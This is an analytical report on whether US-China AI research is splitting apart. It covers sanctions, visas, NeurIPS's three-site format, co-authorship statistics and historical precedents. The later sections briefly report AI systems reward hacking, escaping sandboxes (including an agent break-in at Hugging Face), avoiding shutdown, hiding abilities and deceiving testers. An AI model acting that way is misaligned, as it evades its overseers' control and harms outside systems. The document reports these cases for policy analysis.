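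The information exemption probably lets the authors put the finished paper on a public website, where NeurIPS participants could read it. They could also send it to a conference outside the United States, if the host country's sanctions allow it. The American and Huawei authors could instead submit a different paper based only on their own work.

OFAC suggested in 2004 that co-writing a paper with a listed institution can be a prohibited service. If so, the American author may need a licence for the joint research itself, long before the submission deadline. Working with Huawei is easier, as long as the author shares only research meant for open publication and sends no restricted equipment or software.

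The author's university may be stricter than the law. The Pentagon also publishes a list of foreign institutions, mainly in China and Russia, that it has linked to what it calls problematic activity. The University of Southern California's staff guide, *Restricted Parties*, warns that the published list may be incomplete and tells staff to contact the compliance office even if an institution is not on it. A cautious professor could reasonably decide that this is too much administrative work for one paper.

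That kind of caution seems common. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren Mengye of New York University, a communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, said people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. No list forbids an ordinary talk about published research. These are two people's impressions, but they fit what happened at IEEE and NeurIPS, which had lawyers and still went further than they had to.

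### Visas and travel bans

Sanctions lists mostly name organisations, while entry rules apply to people, often based on their nationality. In June 2025 President Trump banned most travel to the United States by citizens of 12 countries, including Iran. An Iranian who worked at a British university and had no connection to any listed institution could still submit a paper to an American conference but probably not present it there.

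Even without a ban, the visa application alone can keep people away. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never been to NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes so much time. He told The Transmitter that he did not think any of these conferences was worth it. People like him don't appear in figures on visa refusals, because they never apply.

US rules for Chinese researchers depend on the kind of visa. A 2020 proclamation barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military from entering on student or exchange visas. It did not cover business visitor visas, which researchers normally use when they come for a week to present a paper. A Chinese scientist with such links could therefore attend a conference in California but not spend a year in the laboratory of someone they met there. Consular officials can still refuse visitor visas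 for other reasons, and they have refused many Russian applicants.

Holding a conference outside the United States helps some people but may not help others. In 2018 and 2019 NeurIPS took place in Canada, which refused visas to dozens of African AI researchers who wanted to attend, although their countries were not in conflict with Canada. Organisers who move a conference to avoid one country's entry rules need to check who would have trouble entering the new host country.

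China also limits travel, though less openly. According to press reports in early 2025, the authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials reportedly feared that these travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by the Americans. In March 2026 Reuters cited reports that China had barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators examined its $2 billion sale to Meta.

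The Manus case concerned an acquisition, not a scientific meeting, so it is weak evidence of what happens to academics. Chinese scientists went to the IDAIS meeting in Venice in 2024, and Tsinghua professors signed the London statement in April 2026, so there is evidently no general ban on AI scientists travelling to the West. But a researcher at a leading company might need permission that a university professor doesn't. A refusal would rarely become public, and the organisers might hear only that the researcher was busy.

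This could matter more for AI safety than for AI research in general. A large conference loses little if one engineer stays in Beijing, because somebody else can present the paper, but a small meeting on the safety of the most advanced models may need one of the few people who know how a particular company tests them.

### One conference in three places

NeurIPS has responded to travel problems by meeting in more than one country. In 2025 the main conference was in San Diego, and a second site in Mexico City was added partly for people who had trouble getting American visas. In 2026 it has three sites, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

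The three sites suit people with different travel problems. An Iranian who cannot enter the United States might be able to go to Paris or Sydney. A foreign student in Georgia who fears not being let back into the United States can go to Atlanta without crossing a border. The sanctions rule applies wherever the conference is held, because the foundation is an American organisation.

Authors gave their preferences for a site by 30 September, and the organisers then assigned each paper to one. NeurIPS's *Author Registration* (2026) says authors can't move a poster to another location under any circumstances. An author whose paper is assigned to Atlanta therefore can't present it in Paris if they don't get an American visa.

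Each accepted paper has one reserved place at its site, which any of its authors can take. An international team can therefore send a co-author with the right passport, but a team whose members all need the same visa and all fail to get it can't send anyone. Authors who cancelled by 5 November got a refund, but anyone still waiting for a visa decision on that date had to give up the place or risk losing the fee.

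Workshops are also split, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Almost all the organisers got the site they preferred. In a small field such as AI safety, the split could separate people who would otherwise have met. If researchers from China mostly go to Sydney and those who don't want to risk their American visas go to Atlanta, more people will attend, but fewer people from the two groups will meet. NeurIPS has not published figures that would show whether this is happening.

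### What remote attendance loses

People who can't travel at all can buy a virtual pass, which requires no visa or flight and costs the organisers little. Sanctions still apply, because selling a virtual pass to an institution on the SDN list is still a sale.

Talks probably lose the least online, because viewers hear the same words, see the same slides and can replay anything that was hard to follow. Posters lose more. At a poster session, an author stands beside a summary of the paper and answers questions from people walking past, many of whom had not planned to read it. Online, people have to choose to look up the paper. An author in Tehran or Shenzhen whose co-author presents the poster in Sydney will get the feedback second-hand, if at all.

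Time zones make this worse. A session at 9 a.m. in Sydney starts at 6 a.m. in Beijing, and at 10 p.m. in London and 5 p.m. in New York the previous day. People who join from home also tend to have a normal day's work to do.

Researchers also find jobs and collaborators at conferences. Reuters describes NeurIPS as a place where companies recruit, and much of that recruiting happens at dinners and exhibition stands. A student with a virtual pass could still apply online for advertised jobs, but would miss the chance to meet employers who had not yet advertised theirs. The loss is probably greatest for young researchers and for those from countries with few people in the field, since established scientists already have contacts.

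When a dialogue between rival countries moves online, the main loss may be privacy. People who meet in person can go for a walk and talk without a record. On a video call, any participant can secretly record it, and a government may be listening. A scientist from Beijing or Washington who wants to admit that a safety test failed has good reason to wait for a meeting in person. The Chatham House Rule doesn't solve this, because it only binds people who have agreed to follow it.

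Remote meetings work better when people already know each other and have a task to finish. Organisers of a safety dialogue could follow the example of the UN's scientific panel by holding one meeting in a country everyone can enter and continuing the work by video call.

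## Is AI research splitting into national blocs?

AI research is partly splitting into blocs around the United States and China. Researchers in the two countries still write more AI papers with each other than with researchers in any other country. But since 2000 these joint papers have grown more slowly than the two countries' other foreign partnerships would suggest, and their share has probably been falling since about 2019. People often use "decoupling" to mean either an outright fall in the number of joint papers or a number that falls behind what the countries' size predicts. Most of the evidence covers AI research in general, with very little on AI safety.

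### Why raw counts mislead

MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, cites a database with 64,325 joint US-Chinese AI publications from 2010 to 2021. That was nearly three times the US-British total, the next highest. But the United States and China have the most AI researchers, so they would publish many papers together even if researchers chose foreign partners at random.

Totals also depend heavily on what counts as an AI paper. The research-data company Digital Science counted about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in the open database OpenAlex. That averages about 62,000 a year, even including years when the field was tiny, so the paper's definition must be much broader than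 Digital Science's.

Gallo and colleagues give an example of how raw counts of joint papers mislead about how closely two countries cooperate. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations and only about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

Percentages only partly solve this problem. A country as large as the United States will account for a big share of almost every other country's collaborations, so a big share doesn't show that two countries have an unusually close tie.

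### Comparing real ties with random ones

Gallo and colleagues compared the real pattern of collaboration with random ones to account for the size of both partner countries. They first drew a network for each year, linking two countries if their researchers wrote an AI paper together and weighting each link by the number of such papers. They made a second set of networks by counting the citations from each country's papers to the other's.

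They then generated 500 random networks for each year. In these, each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of collaborations, but chance decides who works with whom. Technically, they used the probability distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond those two facts. The random networks give an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries, and the difference between the real and expected numbers becomes a z-score:

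z = (w − E[w]) / σ[w]

Here w is the real number of joint papers, E[w] is the average across the random networks, and σ[w] is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies between those networks. If the random networks gave France and Tunisia 12 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the real number, 52, would have a z-score of (52 − 12) / 12, or about 3.3. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its average z-score from 2017 to 2021 was above 2.

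The method is much better at finding unusually strong ties than unusually weak ones, because the standard deviation for two countries that collaborate a lot is about as large as the expected number of joint papers. If the expected number of US-Chinese papers were 5,000 and the actual number were zero, the z-score would be only about −1. The trend in the US-China score is therefore more informative than its level.

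### Two poles

The number of AI papers written jointly by US and Chinese researchers rose steadily from the 1990s to 2021, and since 2008 no other pair of countries has had more. But the expected number rose faster, so between 2000 and 2021 the actual number fell further below it, as measured by z-score. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

The United States and China had similar numbers of international collaborations, but the United States had significant ties with 46 countries, spread across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The 17 include Hong Kong, which the study counts separately from mainland China.

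Gallo and colleagues then looked at how the 30 countries that publish the most AI research had moved in relation to the United States and China. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. Russia and Brazil moved towards China, while India, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved towards both. Russia moved before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Western and Northern Europe's share of Russian collaborations in all sciences was already falling.

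These findings describe how ties changed over the period rather than how strong they were at the end. India, for example, moved sharply away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end.

Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models to check their results. One adjusts for random variation in the countries' totals. The other starts from the real network and repeatedly swaps partners between papers, which keeps each country's total exactly the same. For example, a French-Italian paper and a US-Chinese paper become a French-Chinese paper and a US-Italian paper.

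| Country | Main model | Adjusted model | Partner swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Same | Same |
| India, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Same | Same |
| France, Netherlands, Israel | Towards both | Towards both | Towards only one |
| Italy, Canada, Japan | Towards both | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia | Towards China | Towards both | Towards neither |

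All three models show the United States and China moving apart, and the gap is wider in the adjusted model than in the main one. Whether any countries are moving closer to both is much less certain, because none appear under partner swapping.

Gallo and colleagues prefer their main model because partner swapping rarely breaks up strong ties. The procedure accepts a swap with a probability of one divided by the product of the two ties' weights. For two ties of 1,000 papers each, the probability is one in a million, so the computer may stop long before it has mixed the network properly. The objection is reasonable, but much of their policy advice concerns "bridge" countries that could connect the two blocs, and whether France or Italy is becoming one depends on the choice of model.

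### Is politics the cause?

Gallo and colleagues write that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, which suggests a deliberate choice. Their data can't show that.

The gap was already widening in the 2000s, so recent policy may have widened it further but can't have started it. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics, ran from 2018 to 2022. The AI papers in the study end in 2021, so they cover only the first few years of the initiative, and the pandemic disrupted two of those.

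Large countries on good terms have also moved apart. Ties among the leading European producers, including Britain, Germany, France and Italy, fell further below the expected level, while their ties with smaller neighbours grew closer. As more small countries take up AI research and work with a nearby large one, ties between large countries make up a smaller share of the total. A similar shift probably explains part of the US-China gap.

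*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* puts China's share of the world's AI publications at less than 5% in 2000 and nearly 36% in 2025, so Chinese researchers now have far more potential partners at home. That alone would not explain why there are fewer US-Chinese papers than the model predicts, because the prediction is based on each country's international collaborations, not on its total output. If Chinese researchers had simply worked less with all foreigners, the predicted number would have fallen too. The speed of China's rise may still matter, because partnerships take years to form.

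Barriers to travel and funding probably don't explain everything either, because citations also fell behind, and citing a paper doesn't require a visa or a grant. However, people may be more likely to cite colleagues they have met.

Counting joint papers by affiliation rather than nationality can also make a researcher's move look like the end of a collaboration. If a Chinese scientist at Stanford returns to Beijing, their papers with colleagues in Beijing no longer count as US-Chinese. Someone with posts in both countries may produce a "joint" paper alone. The China Initiative prosecuted academics mainly for not properly disclosing Chinese ties on grant applications, which gave people with two posts a reason to drop one. Some of the measured decline in collaboration may therefore come from researchers dropping affiliations rather than from fewer people working together.

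### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest the split continued after 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025. They describe a network led by the West until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, a peak in collaboration from 2017 to 2021 and a "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. The lead researcher, Marina Zhang, told The Wire China that the US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has been declining.

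A few years earlier, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had noticed a slight dip after 2019, but this might only have reflected recent papers missing from the data. Zhang's figures, which run to 2025, make that explanation less likely. They don't quite match the steady rise to 2021 that Gallo and colleagues found, perhaps because OpenAlex includes many publications that Web of Science leaves out.

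The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, also found a peak in 2019, but for a much wider area of research. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* describes its analysis of more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. ASPI allowed for the growth of research with a simpler measure than the random networks:

Collaboration intensity = joint papers / √(output of country A × output of country B)

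If China's output quadruples and America's stays the same, the number of joint papers has to double to keep the intensity constant. ASPI also gives a joint paper less weight if it has authors from third countries. By this measure, US-Chinese collaboration was drifting back towards its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations that involved American scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter by the time of the analysis, though the United States was still China's largest partner.

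ASPI concludes that Western policies to protect research are having an effect. The timing fits, but the pandemic began only months after collaboration peaked and could also explain the decline. Changes in funding test the claim more directly. Britain's national research funding agency says its spending on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Yet collaboration between the two countries levelled off from 2021 without clearly declining. Either researchers found other money or papers from the old grants were still coming out.

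Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* summarises a recent count for AI alone. The magazine WIRED produced the count by using OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, to go through the papers.

| NeurIPS | Papers analysed | US-Chinese papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

The number of joint papers rose while their share fell, as expected from the longer-term studies. But 17 more joint papers in 2025 would have kept the share level, so two years of data don't establish a trend. China also overtook the United States in papers at the conference in 2025 and had more papers that could have had an American co-author.

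Researchers also use each other's models without writing papers together. Llama, made by the American company Meta, featured in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS, and Will Knight's WIRED article, *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, found Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in 63 papers with authors from US organisations. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Knight that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed", but Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any" collaborations between them. Both descriptions are understandable, because anyone can download an open-weight model without speaking to the people who made it, and US-Chinese teams write 3% of papers, so many researchers will never come across one.

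Future collaboration depends partly on today's students, because many Chinese-born researchers form lasting ties while studying in the United States. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If the same is true at other universities, the effect on joint papers may not appear for years. After the NeurIPS dispute, Chinese scientific bodies also asked the organisers of AI conferences in China how to make those conferences more competitive. Stronger Chinese conferences could attract foreigners, but they would also give Chinese researchers less reason to go abroad.

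Collaboration trends differ between AI subfields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that collaboration grew steadily in general AI but remained relatively stable in language processing, while machine learning researchers worked less with industry. A trend for AI as a whole may therefore not hold for a small field such as AI safety.

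### Who writes AI safety papers together?

Most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Among those that do, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner and stayed ahead through 2022. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the countries' shares can't simply be added up.

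China's first place may just reflect its size. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, lists these countries as the most productive from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
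| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |

China published 2.7 times as many AI safety papers as Britain. If Americans wrote fewer than 2.7 times as many papers with Chinese colleagues as with British ones, they collaborated more with Britain relative to its output. Nobody appears to have applied the random-network method to AI safety papers or published a later count of US-Chinese co-authorship in the field, so it is unclear whether US and Chinese AI safety researchers are drifting apart, as AI researchers in general are.

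China's research output has grown much faster than America's, and Tsinghua University has more highly cited AI safety papers than any other organisation. American researchers have far more potential Chinese partners in the field than they did in 2019. If joint papers did not grow at a similar rate, collaboration has weakened relative to the amount of research being done, even if the number of joint papers rose.

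These figures are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine learning model picks out the papers using a very broad definition of AI safety, and that the count leaves out papers published only in Chinese. An earlier release found about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, 30% of them (about 13,500) with American authors. That is more American papers than the newer figures show for 2019 to 2024, even though the field was growing quickly. The method or the underlying data must have changed, so the apparent fall in America's share, from 30% to 21%, is not reliable.

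The definition also includes work that has little to do with advanced AI. The German engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most AI safety papers, ahead of Nvidia and Baidu, probably because of its research on cars and industrial machines. A German-Chinese paper on braking in self-driving cars could count as AI safety cooperation, but it would not be evidence of contact between scientists who worry about losing control of AI.

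Researchers who study the harms of AI are also divided by subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compared safety researchers, who study topics such as deceptive AI and existential risk, with ethics researchers, who study topics such as social bias and present-day harms. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. According to *Whose fairness?* (2026), collaboration in bias research is mainly among a few Western countries, and Chinese authors account for only 1.5% of contributions on general fairness. An American who studies bias is therefore probably less likely to have a Chinese co-author than one who studies safety, and the US-China rivalry is not necessarily the reason.

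Co-authorship counts also miss much of the contact between AI safety researchers. An IDAIS statement or a week of discussion in Singapore may not lead to a co-authored paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* brought together some of the best-known scientists in both countries, but it counts as only one paper.

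## Does lost contact hinder a shared understanding of AI safety?

Lost contact can slow the spread of scientific results and push two research communities towards different subjects, as it did after 1914. In AI safety the effect is probably smaller, because researchers publish most of their papers and many of their models online. Chinese research on AI safety has grown during the rivalry with the United States, and China's standards writers now list many of the dangers that worry Western scientists. Meetings probably matter most for sharing what researchers don't publish, such as the details of a failed safety test.

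The worry about lost contact is that if scientists meet less, results and unwritten know-how will travel more slowly between their countries. Each side would then develop its own terms and rely on its own evidence, until the two disagreed about what the risks are. But any of these steps could fail to occur. Papers may spread results without meetings, for example, and two communities can study different things without disagreeing.

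### Science after 1914

The First World War broke scientific contact much more completely than the rivalry over AI has so far. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers until 1926. Every international conference excluded Germans in 1919, and about half still did in 1924 and 1925. Germany had 70 delegates at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

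Journals also arrived late. Harvard's librarians stamped each issue on arrival, so Iaria and colleagues could compare the stamps with the publication dates. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal Nature took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

To see what scientists missed, Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and identified the country of each author and each cited work. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home.

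Most scientists had probably not seen the newer enemy research, rather than knowing about it and refusing to cite it. Citations to enemy research from before the war, which they had already had a chance to read, did not fall disproportionately.

The two camps also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using an algorithm that measures how similar two texts are based on the words they tend to share. Titles from opposing camps became less similar by half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Titles from different countries in the same camp did not diverge significantly.

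Scientists who had depended on the enemy's best research became less productive. American biochemists, for instance, had relied on leading work from the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. The war itself could have caused some of this difference, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unusual death rates and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

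This is strong evidence that a break in contact slows the spread of results and makes research diverge. It is much weaker evidence about disagreement, because a title shows what a scientist worked on, not what they believed. Journals and conferences also broke down at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the loss of meetings. Today's AI researchers can read a foreign paper on the day it appears. Iaria and colleagues acknowledge that access has become much easier, and think the main difficulty now is picking out the important work from millions of papers. Asking a well-informed colleague abroad is one way to do that.

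German scientists could still work in neutral countries during the boycott. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, for example, held posts in both Göttingen and Copenhagen. German physicists helped create quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, when many conferences still excluded them.

### Soviet mathematics and a Russian crystal

Soviet and Western mathematicians spent much longer apart. The Soviet authorities restricted travel and correspondence for decades, and the two communities came to specialise in different fields. Soviet mathematicians worked a lot on differential equations, for example, while Americans put more effort into statistics.

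Borjas and Doran studied what happened when the separation between Soviet and American mathematicians ended. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work then became less productive. Iaria and colleagues cite this as a case where the number of university posts and journal pages was fixed, so brilliant newcomers displaced others.

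Mathematicians on both sides still accepted the same proofs. Their separation led to specialisation and some duplicated work, but not to rival views of what was true. AI safety researchers can't count on such agreement, because they have no proof that a model is safe. They have to judge how well a laboratory test predicts what the model will do in use, and two groups can judge the same test differently.

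Sometimes a paper leaves out something that readers need. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. Western laboratories could not reproduce the result for about 20 years. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after the Moscow and Glasgow teams had spent time in each other's laboratories. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the work, described the case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). The Russians had not written down everything they knew, such as how to grease the thread that held the crystal. Western physicists also trusted the Russian figures more after watching the Russians work.

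AI safety researchers may have this kind of know-how about testing. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on evaluating loss of control and on testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sheehan also asked how developers can build sandboxes (isolated environments for testing) that reliably contain a model. But a researcher can publish the code of a test, which contains most of the steps, so a test is easier to share than the technique of hanging a crystal from a greased thread.

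### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences are the usual example of contact that narrowed a disagreement between rivals about risk. At a meeting in India in 1964, American participants argued that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous because the other side would respond by building more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues mostly rejected this. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems in talks with President Lyndon Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

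In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and a smaller US-Soviet study group with helping to bring the American argument to Soviet leaders. He thinks a scientist's influence depended heavily on access to those leaders. Few Soviet scientists had it, but an idea that reached the leaders could quickly become policy.

There were also other reasons to limit missile defences. They were expensive and unreliable, and by 1972 the United States was building its own, so the Soviet Union had a reason to want limits. Historians can trace an argument from one scientist to another, but it is much harder to show that the leaders would have decided differently without it.

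Agreement among American and Soviet scientists was not enough to end underground nuclear testing. In 1962, scientists from both countries proposed at a Pugwash conference that sealed automatic stations be used to detect underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations. Their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

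### What papers and models carry

American and Chinese researchers have come to share some of the central terms and ideas in AI safety through published work. One is "reward hacking", in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The best-known early example came from OpenAI in 2016, when an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviewed technical papers from Chinese developers and found reward hacking to be a problem for all their models. In June 2026 the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

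Researchers can also learn from a model without contacting its developers. In January 2026, researchers from a Berkeley training programme and Google DeepMind published a study of two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Colville (2026) explains in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that both models withhold information they have about politically censored subjects. That makes them useful for testing methods of detecting hidden knowledge, because researchers would otherwise have to train a model to lie. The weights are public, so the researchers did not need the developers' help.

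Such work is likely to become more common. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that Chinese models are now the basis for roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Outsiders can learn little about accidents from papers or weights. In the Chinese papers, Colville found agents that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed, and some that crashed a company's own systems. None of the papers described an agent that had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents involving their agents, and OpenAI's included a break-in at Hugging Face. Chinese agents may not have done anything similar, or their developers may not have disclosed it, and an outsider can't tell which.

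Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model had found, but has since removed it and says it will publish future findings through state databases. A scientist from such a company could explain more at a private meeting, but only if the company and the authorities allowed it. Without their permission, more meetings would not help.

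### Chinese AI safety research has grown

The growth of Chinese research is the best argument that rivalry does not prevent a shared understanding. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. That edition found that monthly output rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, The Korea Times reports.

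The two editions may not count papers in the same way, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend. But the Emerging Technology Observatory, using a much broader definition, also found rapid growth between 2019 and 2024. Over much of that time, the share of AI papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together probably fell.

Rivalry has not stopped Chinese scientists from studying AI safety, but they were not isolated, so their work doesn't show that isolation would be harmless. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial dialogues since 2023, and Yoshua Bengio took part in Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026. Chinese researchers could also read everything that Western ones published. A proper test of the effect of lost contact would require a country whose researchers could read Western papers but didn't meet Western researchers.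 Russia comes closest, but it probably has too few AI safety researchers for a useful comparison.

A lack of money may hold back AI safety work in China more than a lack of contact or concern. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the country has 539 billionaires but almost no private funding for independent work on AI safety. Charities have to register and accept government supervision, and the state wants them to help provide services, not set the political agenda. A graduate who cares about AI risk can find an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs, and another conference would not add funding or jobs.

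More papers have not led to much openness about products either. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of the models had published model-specific safety results, and only nine had them by launch.

Concordia AI's figure looks better. Five of ten leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year. The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI counts any developer that reported results with even one release. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for American developers, and Chinese companies may run tests that they don't publish.

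### What "loss of control" means in three documents

If lost contact had caused scientists' vocabularies to diverge, the difference would likely show in the term "loss of control". China's main statement on the subject comes from TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

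TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024, partly to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers, and has revised it every year since. The 2025 version added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of change may exceed what people can foresee or control.

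| Document | What it discusses as loss of control | How far this has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | The systems of late 2025 could not yet cause it |
| UN panel, July 2026 | AI agents violating their instructions, while reliable ways to control them lag behind | Growing evidence, including laboratory cases of systems avoiding shutdown |
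| TC260, September 2026 | AI escaping human control, and also individual agents whose behaviour gets out of hand | Reported cases of models refusing to shut down, hiding their abilities and breaking into real systems |

All three documents concern the same danger, but they define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for an outcome that has not happened. TC260 also uses the Chinese term, *shikong*, for misbehaviour by a single agent, which has happened. A Chinese official could therefore say that loss of control is already a problem, and a Western scientist could say that it has not occurred, even if they agree about what has happened. A shared glossary would fix this confusion fairly easily.

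The similarities are more striking than the differences. TC260 lists models that acquire permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing them and refuse users' instructions. It attributes its examples to industry reports. In one, a model broke out of its test environment and into outside systems to get a better score. This closely resembles OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, which the Chinese drafters could have learned of from the news.

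Ideas have also spread through the scientific assessments. Participants in the July 2026 dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe said that Chinese AI law now contains the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Chinese scientists had advised on that report, so the categories could have spread through personal contact, through people reading the report, or both.

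"AI safety" is a broader term in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260's list of risks is correspondingly long. According to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* in OhmyNews, the list includes the gravest risks that American politicians discuss, along with illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

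The two countries' lists of AI risks differ as a whole, and OhmyNews concludes that the countries enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat. Negotiators could still discuss models that deceive testers, which appear on both lists, and leave out cultural diversity.

People can agree that a risk exists but disagree about how urgent it is. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI in a report, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Some prominent Western scientists, such as Yann LeCun, are at least as sceptical, although they have had ample opportunity to discuss the question with colleagues who disagree.

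### Do researchers' forecasts differ by region?

The clearest regional comparison is ten years old and covers AI researchers in general. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

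Lost contact can't explain this large gap, because all the respondents had published at the same conferences while US-Chinese collaboration was still growing. Many of those who had studied in Asia may also have been working in the United States by then.

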